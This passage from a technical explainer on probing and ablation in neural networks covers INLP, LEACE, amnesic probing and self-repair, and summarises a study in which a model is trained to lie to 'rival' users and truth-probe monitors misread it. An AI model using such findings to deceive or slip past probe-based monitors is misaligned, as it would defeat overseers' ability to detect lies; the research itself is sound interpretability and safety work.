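They also found the opposite mismatch in the middle layers. The probe could not accurately read the count from the shapes' tokens there, but copying A's token from the two-shape image into the one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. Both images contained A, so the copy added no visible shape, and the token must have carried information about the rest of the image. That information was not a precise count, because copying one token from a four-shape image into a one-shape image raised the answer only to 2.

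A researcher who used probe accuracy to find the important tokens would have missed them and picked the inert ones in the final layers. Huang and Chang saw the same patterns in 20 pairs of images, but they tested only one trained network and used very simple images. Their probes also read one token at a time, so they would miss a count spread over several tokens.

Language models may have a similar lag. In every pretrained model that *Refit the Probe* examined, probe accuracy peaked several layers after the point where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. We would expect this if late activations still hold results that have already had most of their effect. The comparison is less clear when a probe scores almost perfectly at many layers, because choosing the "best" layer is then arbitrary.

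### Two labels coincide in the training data

*secret bit → prescribed answer → output*
*secret bit or prescribed answer → probe*

Even a property that the network uses can mislead researchers if they misname it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this problem with a small game. The problem matters for lie detection because researchers have proposed truth probes as monitors for deceptive models. A truth probe that ranks a deceptive model's true and false cases backwards can look like evidence that the model has hidden or erased what it knows.

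In the game, the system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user says they are the model's ally or its rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite value. The prompt assigns a letter to each value, and the letters change between trials to separate the value from the symbol that expresses it. For example, the model might have to answer K for 1 and L for 0 in one trial.

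| User | Truth | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe on ally trials, where the model is honest. The truth and the prescribed answer have the same value in every trial, so a probe for either one is trained on the same activations and labels and ends up with the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. More ally trials would not help distinguish the two probes, and neither would a test on held-out ally trials, because the labels match there too.

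On rival trials the two labels are always opposite, which ties their AUROCs together. The positive examples for the prescribed answer are the negative examples for the truth, so

*AUROC for the truth = P(score when the truth is 1 > score when the truth is 0)*
*AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(score when the truth is 0 > score when the truth is 1)*

One of the two events must happen unless the scores tie. A tie counts as half for each AUROC, so the two AUROCs sum to exactly one. This follows from the labels alone and holds for any model and probe.

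Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B on the game, rewarding true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. The trained model answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At its final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC for the truth of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs, which means it ranked almost every pair of trials backwards. By the identity above, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The truth was still decodable from the same held-out rival activations, where a second probe, fitted to the truth on ally and rival trials together, had an AUROC of 1.000.

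The mixed-fitted probe differs from the ally-fitted probe by more than a reversed sign. The cosine between them at the final layer was about 0.53, whereas a reversed sign alone would give −1. The truth equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of "prescribed answer" and "ally or rival" gives the right value for both groups. The activations must therefore have contained something else from which a linear probe could recover the truth.

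The labels do not determine which of the two an ally-fitted probe will follow on rival trials. In the same model, the probe ranked the truth correctly in the earlier layers and reversed only in the second half of the network. Two other models, one from the Llama family and one from Mistral, learned to give rivals the same value regardless of the bit. Their ally-fitted probes had AUROCs for the truth of 0.815 and 0.969.

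The ambiguity also affects comparisons between prompts. Jayabahu prompted Llama-3.1-8B to lie to rivals, using 15 wordings and no further training. New probes, each fitted on the ally trials for one wording, had AUROCs for the truth on rival trials ranging from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings inverted the model's representation. A single probe, fitted on one wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. For the wording with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, so the usual validation gave no reason to prefer either.

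Freezing a probe is not always safer than refitting it, because a frozen probe can fail when the activations change. When Jayabahu applied a mixed-fitted direction from the original game to a version where the model had to work out the bit, the direction's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a probe refitted on that version reached 1.000. Refitted probes can differ because the fit has changed, so reporting both frozen and refitted results makes it easier to tell whether the activations or the fit changed.

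The study is a single-author preprint about one simple game. In its main experiment, the prompt states the bit, so the mixed-fitted probe may read a leftover copy of the input rather than anything the model has worked out. In a harder version, the prompt instead described two queues and a rule for comparing their lengths. A mixed-fitted probe on Gemma then performed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, compared with layer 4 for a stated bit. The delay is evidence against simple copying, but the model had been instructed to lie and did so on only about half of the rival trials. Three attempts to train the behaviour with rewards failed in this version.

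The comparison between 0.006 and 1.000 is also confounded, because the mixed-fitted probe both saw rival trials and trained on 700 examples instead of about 350. Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal amounts of data, so separating the labels may not account for the whole improvement. Mixed fitting also needs labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which may not be available before the model is first caught. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains why truth probes score below chance in other studies, whose labels may differ in other ways.

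### What each cause predicts for an intervention

When researchers change the component that a probe reads and run the rest of the network, the result they should expect depends on which of the four causes applies.

| Cause | Expected result of changing the component |
|---|---|
| The probe learned the labels | No more effect on the output than the same change along the direction of a probe trained on random labels |
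| The task does not need the property | No change in the output on this task, but possibly on another |
| The decision has already had its effect | No change in the output, although changing the decision at an earlier layer alters both the output and the probe's score |
| Two labels coincide | Depends on the variable: setting the truth to 1 makes the model say 1 to allies and 0 to rivals, while setting the prescribed answer to 1 makes it say 1 to both |

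These predictions assume an intervention that changes what it should and nothing else. Real interventions are less precise. Ravichander and colleagues point out that suppressing a property is more informative when the network's accuracy holds than when it falls. If the network keeps its accuracy after researchers have fully suppressed a property, it doesn't need that property for the task. If accuracy falls, the property may still be unimportant, because the suppression may have damaged something else.

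Jayabahu's steering experiments come closest to testing the prediction for coinciding labels. On the reward-trained Gemma model, steering along the mixed-fitted direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even when the push was larger than a typical activation. Jayabahu also steered a Gemma model that was only following instructions, at layer 32 on rival trials where the bit was 1. Steering along the ally-fitted direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%. The mixed-fitted direction moved it only between 37% and 52%, although it decoded the truth better.

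Pushing towards 1 along the ally-fitted direction made this model more likely to say 1 to rivals, as expected if the direction carried the prescribed answer. Jayabahu cautions that the same push on every trial may bias the model towards one answer without showing which variable it normally uses. The steering runs also did not include ally trials. An attempt to delete the ally-fitted direction was inconclusive because a new probe could still read the bit afterwards.

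When a deletion has no effect, several of these causes may fit equally well. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by refining its internal state over repeated steps. By the last step, linear probes predicted with about 90% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell was correct or whether a rule was broken. Deleting the probes' directions did about as much harm as deleting random ones. The network may hold this information without needing it, or the probes may be detecting consequences of a solution the network has already found. The information may also have survived the deletion along other directions. The state as a whole did matter, since disabling its main part at every step cut accuracy on Sudoku cells by 19.3 points.

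## How an ablation test works

In an ablation test, researchers remove something from a network's activations, run the rest of the network and check whether its behaviour changes. The interpretation depends on what they remove, what they replace it with and what they compare the result with. In toy case B, for example, removing the probe's direction has no effect on the model, while removing the concept reduces its performance to chance.

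### The procedure

Testing a probe's direction takes five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, such as accuracy on a set of questions.
2. Fit the probe, scale its weight vector to a vector *u* of length one, and choose the layer and token positions at which to remove it.
3. Run the network on new inputs up to that layer, and replace each activation *h* at the chosen positions with *h′* = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*.
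4. Run the remaining layers on the edited activations and measure the behaviour.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with control interventions, such as removing random directions, and compare the results.

The formula in step 3 subtracts the part of the activation that lies along *u* and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. For example, if *u* = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (5, 0) has a component of 3 along *u*. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose component along *u* is zero.

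The gradient *g* from the toy models predicts what this edit does. If the rest of the network is linear, the edit changes the output score by −(*h* · *u*)(*g* · *u*). An ablation test therefore measures the product of the component that the probe reads, *h* · *u*, and the sensitivity of the output to that direction, *g* · *u*.

The choice of token positions matters because a language model keeps a separate activation for every token, so information removed at one token may survive at another. The choice of layer matters too, as the deletions in Qwen showed.

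### What replaces the removed component

The formula in step 3 sets the component along *u* to zero, which researchers call zero ablation. If the component normally lies between, say, 9 and 11, setting it to zero takes the network far outside its normal range, and the behaviour may change for that reason alone.

Mean ablation avoids this by setting the component to its average over many inputs, here about 10. The network then receives the same typical value on every input, so the component no longer carries information about the input. But the average can also be a value that the component almost never takes. For example, if the component is close to +1 when the concept is present and close to −1 when it is absent, the average is near 0.

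Researchers can instead resample the component, replacing it with its value on another input chosen at random. Each replacement is then a value that the network produces, though it may not fit with the rest of the activation. Some replacements also come from inputs with the same label as the original, so the concept does not change in those cases.

### Removing the probe's direction from the toy models

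In both toy models the activations have mean zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation are the same. The model outputs the sign of the first coordinate and is right 84% of the time.

In case A the activation is (*z* + *n*, *n*) and the probe's weight vector is (1, −1), so *u* = (1, −1)/√2. The component along *u* is *z*/√2, and the part to subtract is (*z*/2, −*z*/2). This leaves

*h′ = (z/2 + n, z/2 + n)*

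The model now sees the concept at half its former strength with the same noise. When *z* is +1, it is right if *n* is greater than −½, which happens 69% of the time. (With resampling, half of the replacements match the true label and leave accuracy at 84%, while the other half cancel the concept and leave 50%, for an average of 67%.)

The drop from 84% to 69% understates how much the model depends on the concept, because the edit removed only half of the concept from the coordinate the model uses. It also moved some of the concept into the second coordinate, which held none before. A new probe trained on the edited activations would be right 69% of the time.

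In case B the activation is (*z* + *n*, *z*) and the probe's weight vector is (0, 1). Projecting out this direction leaves (*z* + *n*, 0). The model does not use the second coordinate, so its accuracy stays at 84%. A new probe can also reach 84% by reading the first coordinate.

### Removing everything a linear probe can read

If a new probe can still detect the concept after one projection, researchers can project out that probe's direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced this method, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), in *Null It Out* and used it to remove gender from GloVe word embeddings. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating words with male and female associations fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

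INLP can remove much more than the concept. In both toy cases, the second round removes the only direction that still varies, leaving (0, 0). This removes the noise along with the concept, so the model has nothing left to base an answer on.

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions make up the gender subspace. But the number of rounds also depends on which vector each round removes. INLP removes a classifier's weight vector, and unless that vector lines up with the difference between the class averages, some of that difference survives. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) instead projected out the difference itself. This single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

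*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that all classes have the same average activation if and only if no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess under any convex loss, including squared error and the loss used in logistic regression. For a concept with two values, a linear edit therefore has to cancel the pattern *c*, and cancelling it is sufficient.

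Many edits meet this condition. Least-squares concept erasure, also called LEACE, is the one that changes the activations least on average. For one two-valued concept and activations with mean zero, it is

*h′ = h − c(w · h)/(w · c)*

where *w* is the weight vector of the least-squares probe. The edit uses the probe to estimate how much of the concept is present, then shifts the activation back along the pattern by that amount. To check that it works, take the covariance of *h′* with the label. The covariance of *h* is *c* and that of *w* · *h* is *w* · *c*, so the result is *c* − *c*(*w* · *c*)/(*w* · *c*) = 0. For activations with another mean, LEACE subtracts the mean before applying *w*, so the average activation stays the same, as in mean ablation.

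In both toy cases, *w* · *h* equals *z* and *w* · *c* equals 1, so LEACE subtracts *z* times the pattern. This leaves the model reading only noise in both cases. In case A, the pattern is (1, 0) and the result is (*n*, *n*). In case B, the pattern is (1, 1) and the result is (*n*, 0).

| What researchers remove | Case A: activation left | Case A: model's accuracy | Case B: activation left | Case B: model's accuracy |
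|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (*z* + *n*, *n*) | 84% | (*z* + *n*, *z*) | 84% |
| Weight vector, by projection | (*z*/2 + *n*, *z*/2 + *n*) | 69% | (*z* + *n*, 0) | 84% |
| Two rounds of INLP | (0, 0) | 50%, by guessing | (0, 0) | 50%, by guessing |
| Pattern, by projection | (0, *n*) | 50%, by guessing | (*n*/2, −*n*/2) | 50% |
| Concept, by LEACE | (*n*, *n*) | 50% | (*n*, 0) | 50% |

Projecting out the pattern also equalises the class averages, but in case A it deletes the first coordinate, including its noise. The mean squared change to the activation is 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. *LEACE* uses a nearly identical example to show why the smallest edit is generally not an orthogonal projection.

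The two case B results, 84% and 50%, are consistent because the tests measure different things. Projecting out the weight vector tests whether the model uses the probe's direction, and in case B it doesn't. LEACE tests whether the model uses the concept's linearly readable information at this layer, and it does, through the noisy copy. If the rest of the network is linear, the first test depends on the dot product of the gradient with the weight vector, and the second on its dot product with the pattern. The same two quantities led to the different TCAV results. A drop after LEACE is therefore no evidence that the probe found the direction the model uses, and a null result from projecting out a probe's direction does not show that the model ignores the concept.

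*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can still be informative about a concept, as measured by AUROC, when examples with and without the concept have the same average score. Suppose examples with the concept score +1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise, while examples without it always score 0. Both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 0.9.

### Controls

Almost any damage to a network can lower its performance, so a drop in accuracy means little by itself. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. In case A, projecting out the weight vector gives a score of 1 − 69/84, or about 0.18. LEACE leaves the model with no information about the concept, but its score is only about 0.41 because guessing still gets half of the answers right. The score therefore has to be compared with its value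 at chance.

The most common control is to remove the same number of random directions as the real test removed. Repeating this with new random directions gives a range of effects. If the tested direction were no different from a random one, the chance that removing it would do more damage than removing each of 99 random directions would be 1 in 100.

Two ablations that remove the same number of directions can still change the activations by different amounts. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random direction accounts for 1/2,048 of the total variance on average, while a direction that separates two classes may account for far more. A second control therefore adds to each activation a random vector as long as the one the real test subtracted. If this does as much damage as the real test, the size of the edit may explain the result.

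An experiment in *LEACE* shows how much an ablation's result depends on the removal method. It erased part of speech from the input to every layer of several language models, fitting each layer's edit after applying the earlier ones, since every edit changes the activations that later layers receive. In the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, erasing random subspaces of equal rank left the prediction loss at its original 0.69 bits per byte of text. LEACE raised the loss to 1.73. SAL, an older method that projects out the class differences without adjusting for correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24. Using only SAL would therefore have led to an overestimate of how much the model relies on part of speech.

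Even LEACE may have removed too much in some models. It raised the loss of the largest Pythia model from 0.62 to 3.20, which is higher than the 2.66 obtained by predicting each token from its overall frequency alone. Losing part-of-speech information should not make a model worse than a predictor that ignores context, so some of the damage probably has another cause. The random control doesn't rule this out, because it matched only the rank of the edit.

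Testing an ablation on unrelated tasks helps separate a specific effect from general damage. In one experiment in *LEACE*, a classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's representations of short biographies. Erasing gender from the representations lowered its accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%, but the typical gap between how often it recognised men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised its accuracy to 78.1% and widened the gap again to 0.158. An edit that only damaged the representations would probably have lowered accuracy more. Barez and colleagues measure specificity with a score that divides the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours tested, including the target. The score depends on the choice of comparison tasks, so researchers should report the separate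 effects too.

Researchers should fit the direction on one set of examples and measure the behaviour on another, because a direction can also fit quirks of its training examples. They should also report a confidence interval. With 100 test questions, an accuracy of 84% has a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 7 points. Researchers can compare accuracy more precisely by running the same questions with and without the ablation and computing the interval from the change on each question.

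These controls mainly guard against false positives. Barez and colleagues warn that when removing the direction has no effect, other copies of the information or other routes through the network may have preserved the behaviour.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to make such tests systematic. It used INLP to remove six grammatical and semantic properties from BERT and measured how well BERT could still predict words. The first experiment edited the final layer's 768-dimensional activations just before BERT turns them into word predictions. The input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT predicted it correctly 94% of the time before any removal.

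| Property | Probe's accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
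| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a property that a probe can read but the last step does not need. The probes had learned something, since they scored above the roughly 59% expected from always guessing the more common label, but removing what they read did not lower BERT's accuracy. The small gains may be noise. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries earlier in the network. In a later experiment with hidden words, removing phrase-boundary information from middle layers lowered accuracy somewhat.

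Removing grammatical relations caused the largest drop, 87 points, but removing 738 random directions as a control caused a drop of 82, because either edit deletes nearly the whole activation. There is much better evidence that the model uses the 12-class version of part of speech, because removing it caused a drop of 32 points, compared with 4 for random directions.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with a property's importance (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the number of directions removed varied greatly from one property to another.

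Elazar and colleagues added a second control to check whether INLP had removed something other than the intended property. They attached the correct label to each edited activation as a vector of 32 numbers and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered to 97% for part of speech (12 classes) but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information. Full recovery is weaker evidence of a selective removal than it seems, because attaching labels and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been removed.

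They repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, as in BERT's training, which lowered its accuracy before any removal to 57%. Removing part-of-speech information (12 classes) reduced this to 33%, while removing random directions reduced it to 55%. The errors also fit the removed property, a pattern that general damage would not obviously produce. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners (words such as "the"), but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Among 12,700 places that called for a determiner, conjunction or punctuation mark, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times afterwards.

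A replication in *LEACE*, again with the words visible to BERT, shows how the removal method can affect which layer seems important. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by guessing the most common class. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues, who subtracted the damage caused by removing random directions, had also found the largest effect at layer 11, even though probes could read part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer.

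### Grammatical number in BERT

BERT may not need a given property to predict words in general. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) used a task that requires the property being removed, grammatical number. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", the verb has to agree with "boy" rather than with the nearer noun "keys". The researchers hid the verb and counted BERT as correct if it gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". Earlier work had shown that BERT does this well on their dataset of Wikipedia sentences, so it must use some information about number. The experiment could then test whether BERT used the encoding that a probe had found.

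The experiment used separate probes trained on nouns, visible verbs and hidden verbs, plus probes trained on nouns and verbs together. INLP was used to remove the directions each probe relied on, one layer at a time, at either the subject noun or the hidden verb. Removing the noun probe's directions at the noun impaired subject-verb agreement only up to layer 8, while removing the hidden-verb probe's directions at the verb impaired it only from about layer 9 onwards. This is consistent with number information moving from the noun's position to the verb's during the first eight layers and staying there afterwards.

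The researchers also swapped the removals, taking the verb probes' directions out of the noun and the noun probe's directions out of the hidden verb. Neither change hurt agreement. This is a stricter control than removing random directions, because each of these directions carries grammatical number for some words in the same network. The results make general damage an unlikely explanation for the drops and indicate that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs.

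A probe trained on both kinds of word could hide this difference. Lasri and colleagues found that such a probe predicted number almost perfectly, but that removing its directions had little effect at the hidden verb. Researchers who tested only this probe, and only at the verb, could have concluded that BERT does not use number there.

A different intervention supports this account of how the information moves. Blocking the attention heads from moving information directly from the noun to the hidden verb lowered accuracy by at most about 10 points. Blocking them from moving it from the noun to any other token lowered accuracy by up to about 40 points, and the effect was largest when the block covered layers 2 to 8. Much of the number information must therefore reach the verb through other words in the sentence.

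## Why ablation results can mislead

An ablation can mislead in two ways. The behaviour may survive even though the model uses the concept (a false negative), or it may change for some reason other than the loss of the concept (a false positive). Researchers usually need further measurements to detect either error.

### Removing the wrong vector

Projecting out the probe's weight vector in toy case B gave a false negative. *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, reports similar failures in language models. It tested directions for refusal and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four model families. For each behaviour, the author found one direction by subtracting the class averages and another by logistic regression, then used each direction to detect the behaviour, to steer it, and to remove it by projection. According to the post, every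 direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and pushing harder along it changed the behaviour more, but projecting it out had much less consistent effects.

| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference of means | Removing the logistic regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Less refusal | Less refusal |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Refusal rose by 3 points | Less refusal |
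| Llama-3, sycophancy | Less sycophancy | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | No reduction | No reduction at three of four checkpoints |

The Llama-3 sycophancy result resembles case B, where only removing the pattern worked. Gemma-2 shows the reverse, which the post attributes to a confound in the difference of means. For example, if the prompts a model refuses also tend to be more formal, the difference of means points partly along whatever drives refusal and partly along formality. If formality makes up most of that direction, removing the direction mainly removes formality.

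For example, suppose refusal depends only on the first coordinate, *x*, and the second coordinate, *y*, holds formality. If the class averages are (1, 3) and (−1, −3), projecting out the direction (1, 3)/√10 changes the first coordinate to 0.9*x* − 0.3*y*. On prompts where formality no longer accompanies refusal, 90% of the signal in *x* remains. On prompts like those used for fitting, both class averages of the new first coordinate are 0, because the 0.9*x* and 0.3*y* terms cancel. If later layers depend linearly on *x*, the confound can explain a null result only when the ablation test uses different prompts or tokens from the fit. That explanation is plausible here because the post's procedure removes the direction at every token.

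To detect a confound, the author finds the direction along which activations vary most within each class, projects it out and recomputes the difference of means. In the example, if formality varies most, this gives (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.32 with the original direction. In Gemma-2, the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.54, and removing the new one lowered refusal by 17 points. In Mistral, the cosine was 0.12. In Llama-3, it was at least 0.92 for refusal and 1.00 for sycophancy, so the correction changed these directions little.

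The post turns this into a rule for researchers, who would use the corrected direction if the cosine is below 0.80 and accept it only if the confidence interval for the change in behaviour excludes zero on the expected side. Across 22 combinations of model, behaviour and method, applying the rule identified a working direction in all 17 cases that had one and flagged the other 5. This is weak evidence because it comes from one author and two behaviours, and the threshold lies in a gap between 0.55 and 0.92 in the same data, so the 22 cases don't test it. The post's table also lists an AUROC of 0.49 for the difference of means in Mistral, which conflicts with the claim that every direction detected its behaviour. General damage could also pass the check, because the rule compares the change with zero rather than with the effect of removing random directions.

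### Copies and non-linear encodings

Removing a vector the model uses may not change its behaviour if the model can get the same information elsewhere. In BERT, for instance, removing grammatical number from the noun had no effect after layer 8. By then, the verb's position also contained that information. Fitting new probes at other tokens and removing the concept from all of them together can expose such copies.

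In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) gave networks trained for natural language inference pairs of sentences that differ in one noun phrase. Whether the second sentence follows from the first depends on two features. One is the relation between the nouns, such as "dog" and "animal". The other is whether the context allows a step from the narrower term to the broader one ("I saw a dog", so "I saw an animal") or from the broader to the narrower ("I saw no animal", so "I saw no dog"). They edited the single activation that the network's classification head reads, so no later layer or other token could restore what they removed.

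In one RoBERTa model, INLP cut a probe's accuracy for the noun relation from 80.6% to 40.2%, but the model's own accuracy stayed at about 80%. Removing the context feature, or both features together, also changed the model's accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the correct answer itself cut a probe's accuracy for the answer from 78.1% to 40.6%, but lowered the model's accuracy by only 1.6 points.

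The model cannot answer correctly without information about the answer, so the removal must have left some behind. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the activations are highly redundant and that INLP removed too few directions. Redundancy alone does not explain the numbers, because if the classification head were entirely linear, a new probe with the head's weights would do about as well as the model. Either the head reads the answer non-linearly, or the probes missed information that was still linearly readable.

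Removing the answer is a useful positive control, because if a method can do this without hurting the model, its null results for other features are weak evidence that the model doesn't use them. Results also varied by model. Another RoBERTa model lost 16.5 points when the answer was removed. In two BERT models, INLP changed the probe's accuracy for the answer by less than half a point, so it had removed almost nothing and the models' unchanged accuracy was uninformative.

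The researchers then tried the opposite edit, which they call mnestic probing. They kept only the directions that the probes found and deleted everything else. The model's accuracy rose steeply as they kept more directions for the answer or for the two features combined, and nearly as steeply for the noun relation. For the context feature, it rose little faster than with random directions. This test needs many random comparisons, because keeping as few as three random directions sometimes restored the original accuracy.

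A non-linear encoding can survive perfect linear erasure. Suppose two coordinates are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely, and the concept is present when they are equal. Each coordinate averages zero both with and without the concept, so a linear probe trained by logistic regression does no better than guessing, and LEACE has nothing to remove. A later layer can still compare the two signs. A non-linear probe trained on the edited activations would reveal that the information remains, but not whether the model uses it.

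### Self-repair

Later parts of a network can also compensate for an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one layer at a time in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model while it completed factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured the logit of the model's top answer, the score that the model converts into a probability. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to this logit while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated and the outputs of later layers can change in response. If later layers build on the ablated one, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

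In one example from the Chinchilla model, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, normally lower the top answer's logit, but they lowered it less once the attention layer supporting that answer was ablated. At the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Kevin Wang and colleagues had seen similar "backup" heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that they were caused by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because Chinchilla was trained without it.

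Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define

*self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect*

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3, the part of the loss that other components made up. Experiments found self-repair in several model families and sizes, but it was partial and varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, it was sometimes close to zero and sometimes so large that the model's prediction improved. Researchers therefore cannot correct an ablation result by assuming a fixed share has been repaired.

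Some self-repair needs no backup component. Before producing logits, a model divides the residual stream by a number *S* that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which gives a smaller divisor *S′* and so enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer whose output nothing else reads,

*change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the direct effect*

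If the original logit is 10, the ratio *S/S′* is 1.02 and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so rescaling makes up 0.19 of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, the ratio was above 1 for 91% with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

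Researchers can check for self-repair by repeating an ablation while holding the outputs of all later components, and the normalisation divisor, at their original values. If the logit falls much further than in the ordinary ablation, later components have been compensating. Neither paper ablated directions, so it is uncertain how much self-repair affects probe tests. Removing a direction at every later layer stops the network from restoring it, but later components can still compensate along other directions.

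### Correlated features

False positives often occur because the edit removes something else the model needs. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can rely on a correlated feature even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The proof covers probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution when a linear boundary can separate the classes.

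A third toy case shows how this happens. The model again outputs the sign of the first coordinate, but the concept determines only the sign of the second.

| Activation | Correct answer | Concept | Activation after projecting out the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + | present | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | − | absent | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 3) | − | present | (−2, 2) |
| (1, −3) | + | absent | (2, −2) |

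A probe that uses only the second coordinate classifies every example correctly, with a margin of 1. The direction (1, 1)/√2 also classifies every example correctly, but with a margin of √2. The maximum-margin probe therefore gives both coordinates equal weight. Projecting out its direction reduces the model's accuracy on the first two rows to chance. If those rows make up 80% of the data, overall accuracy falls from 100% to 60%, although the model never used the concept. A second round of INLP would remove what is left.

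LEACE does less harm in this example. It shifts the first coordinate by only 0.6, so every answer stays correct. But it still changes a coordinate that has nothing to do with the concept, because that coordinate's average differs between the two classes.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that they had trained not to use a concept, by giving them only examples in which the concept had the same value. One was a RoBERTa model that detected whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP should not have affected this model's accuracy, but it eventually lowered it to chance whenever the contradiction and negation labels were correlated in the probe's training data. On two Twitter datasets, INLP pushed accuracy below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that these classifiers used the concept.

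Stopping iterative nullspace projection (INLP) early can leave a classifier more dependent on the concept than it was before the removal. In a synthetic dataset where the task and concept labels agreed 80% of the time, the classifier's accuracy began to drop at step 27. By then, changing the concept in the text moved the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the removal. The projection had mixed the concept into the features that the classifier used.

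Removing random directions is unlikely to expose this error, since they rarely overlap much with the correlated feature. Kumar and colleagues recommend running the removal on a classifier known not to use the concept. Its performance should not change. Researchers can also rebalance the probe's training data so that the two labels are independent. If the drop in performance shrinks, the correlation probably caused part of it.

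### Activations outside the normal range

An edit can also activate parts of a network that are inactive on real inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with a small network that separates class A from class B. One of its hidden units computes *h₁* + *h₂* − *h₃* − *h₄* and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit outputs zero on all four.

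The researchers add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B activation, (0, 0, 1, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. The network now outputs A, as expected if the added direction encodes the class, but only because the addition activated the unit, which no natural input does.

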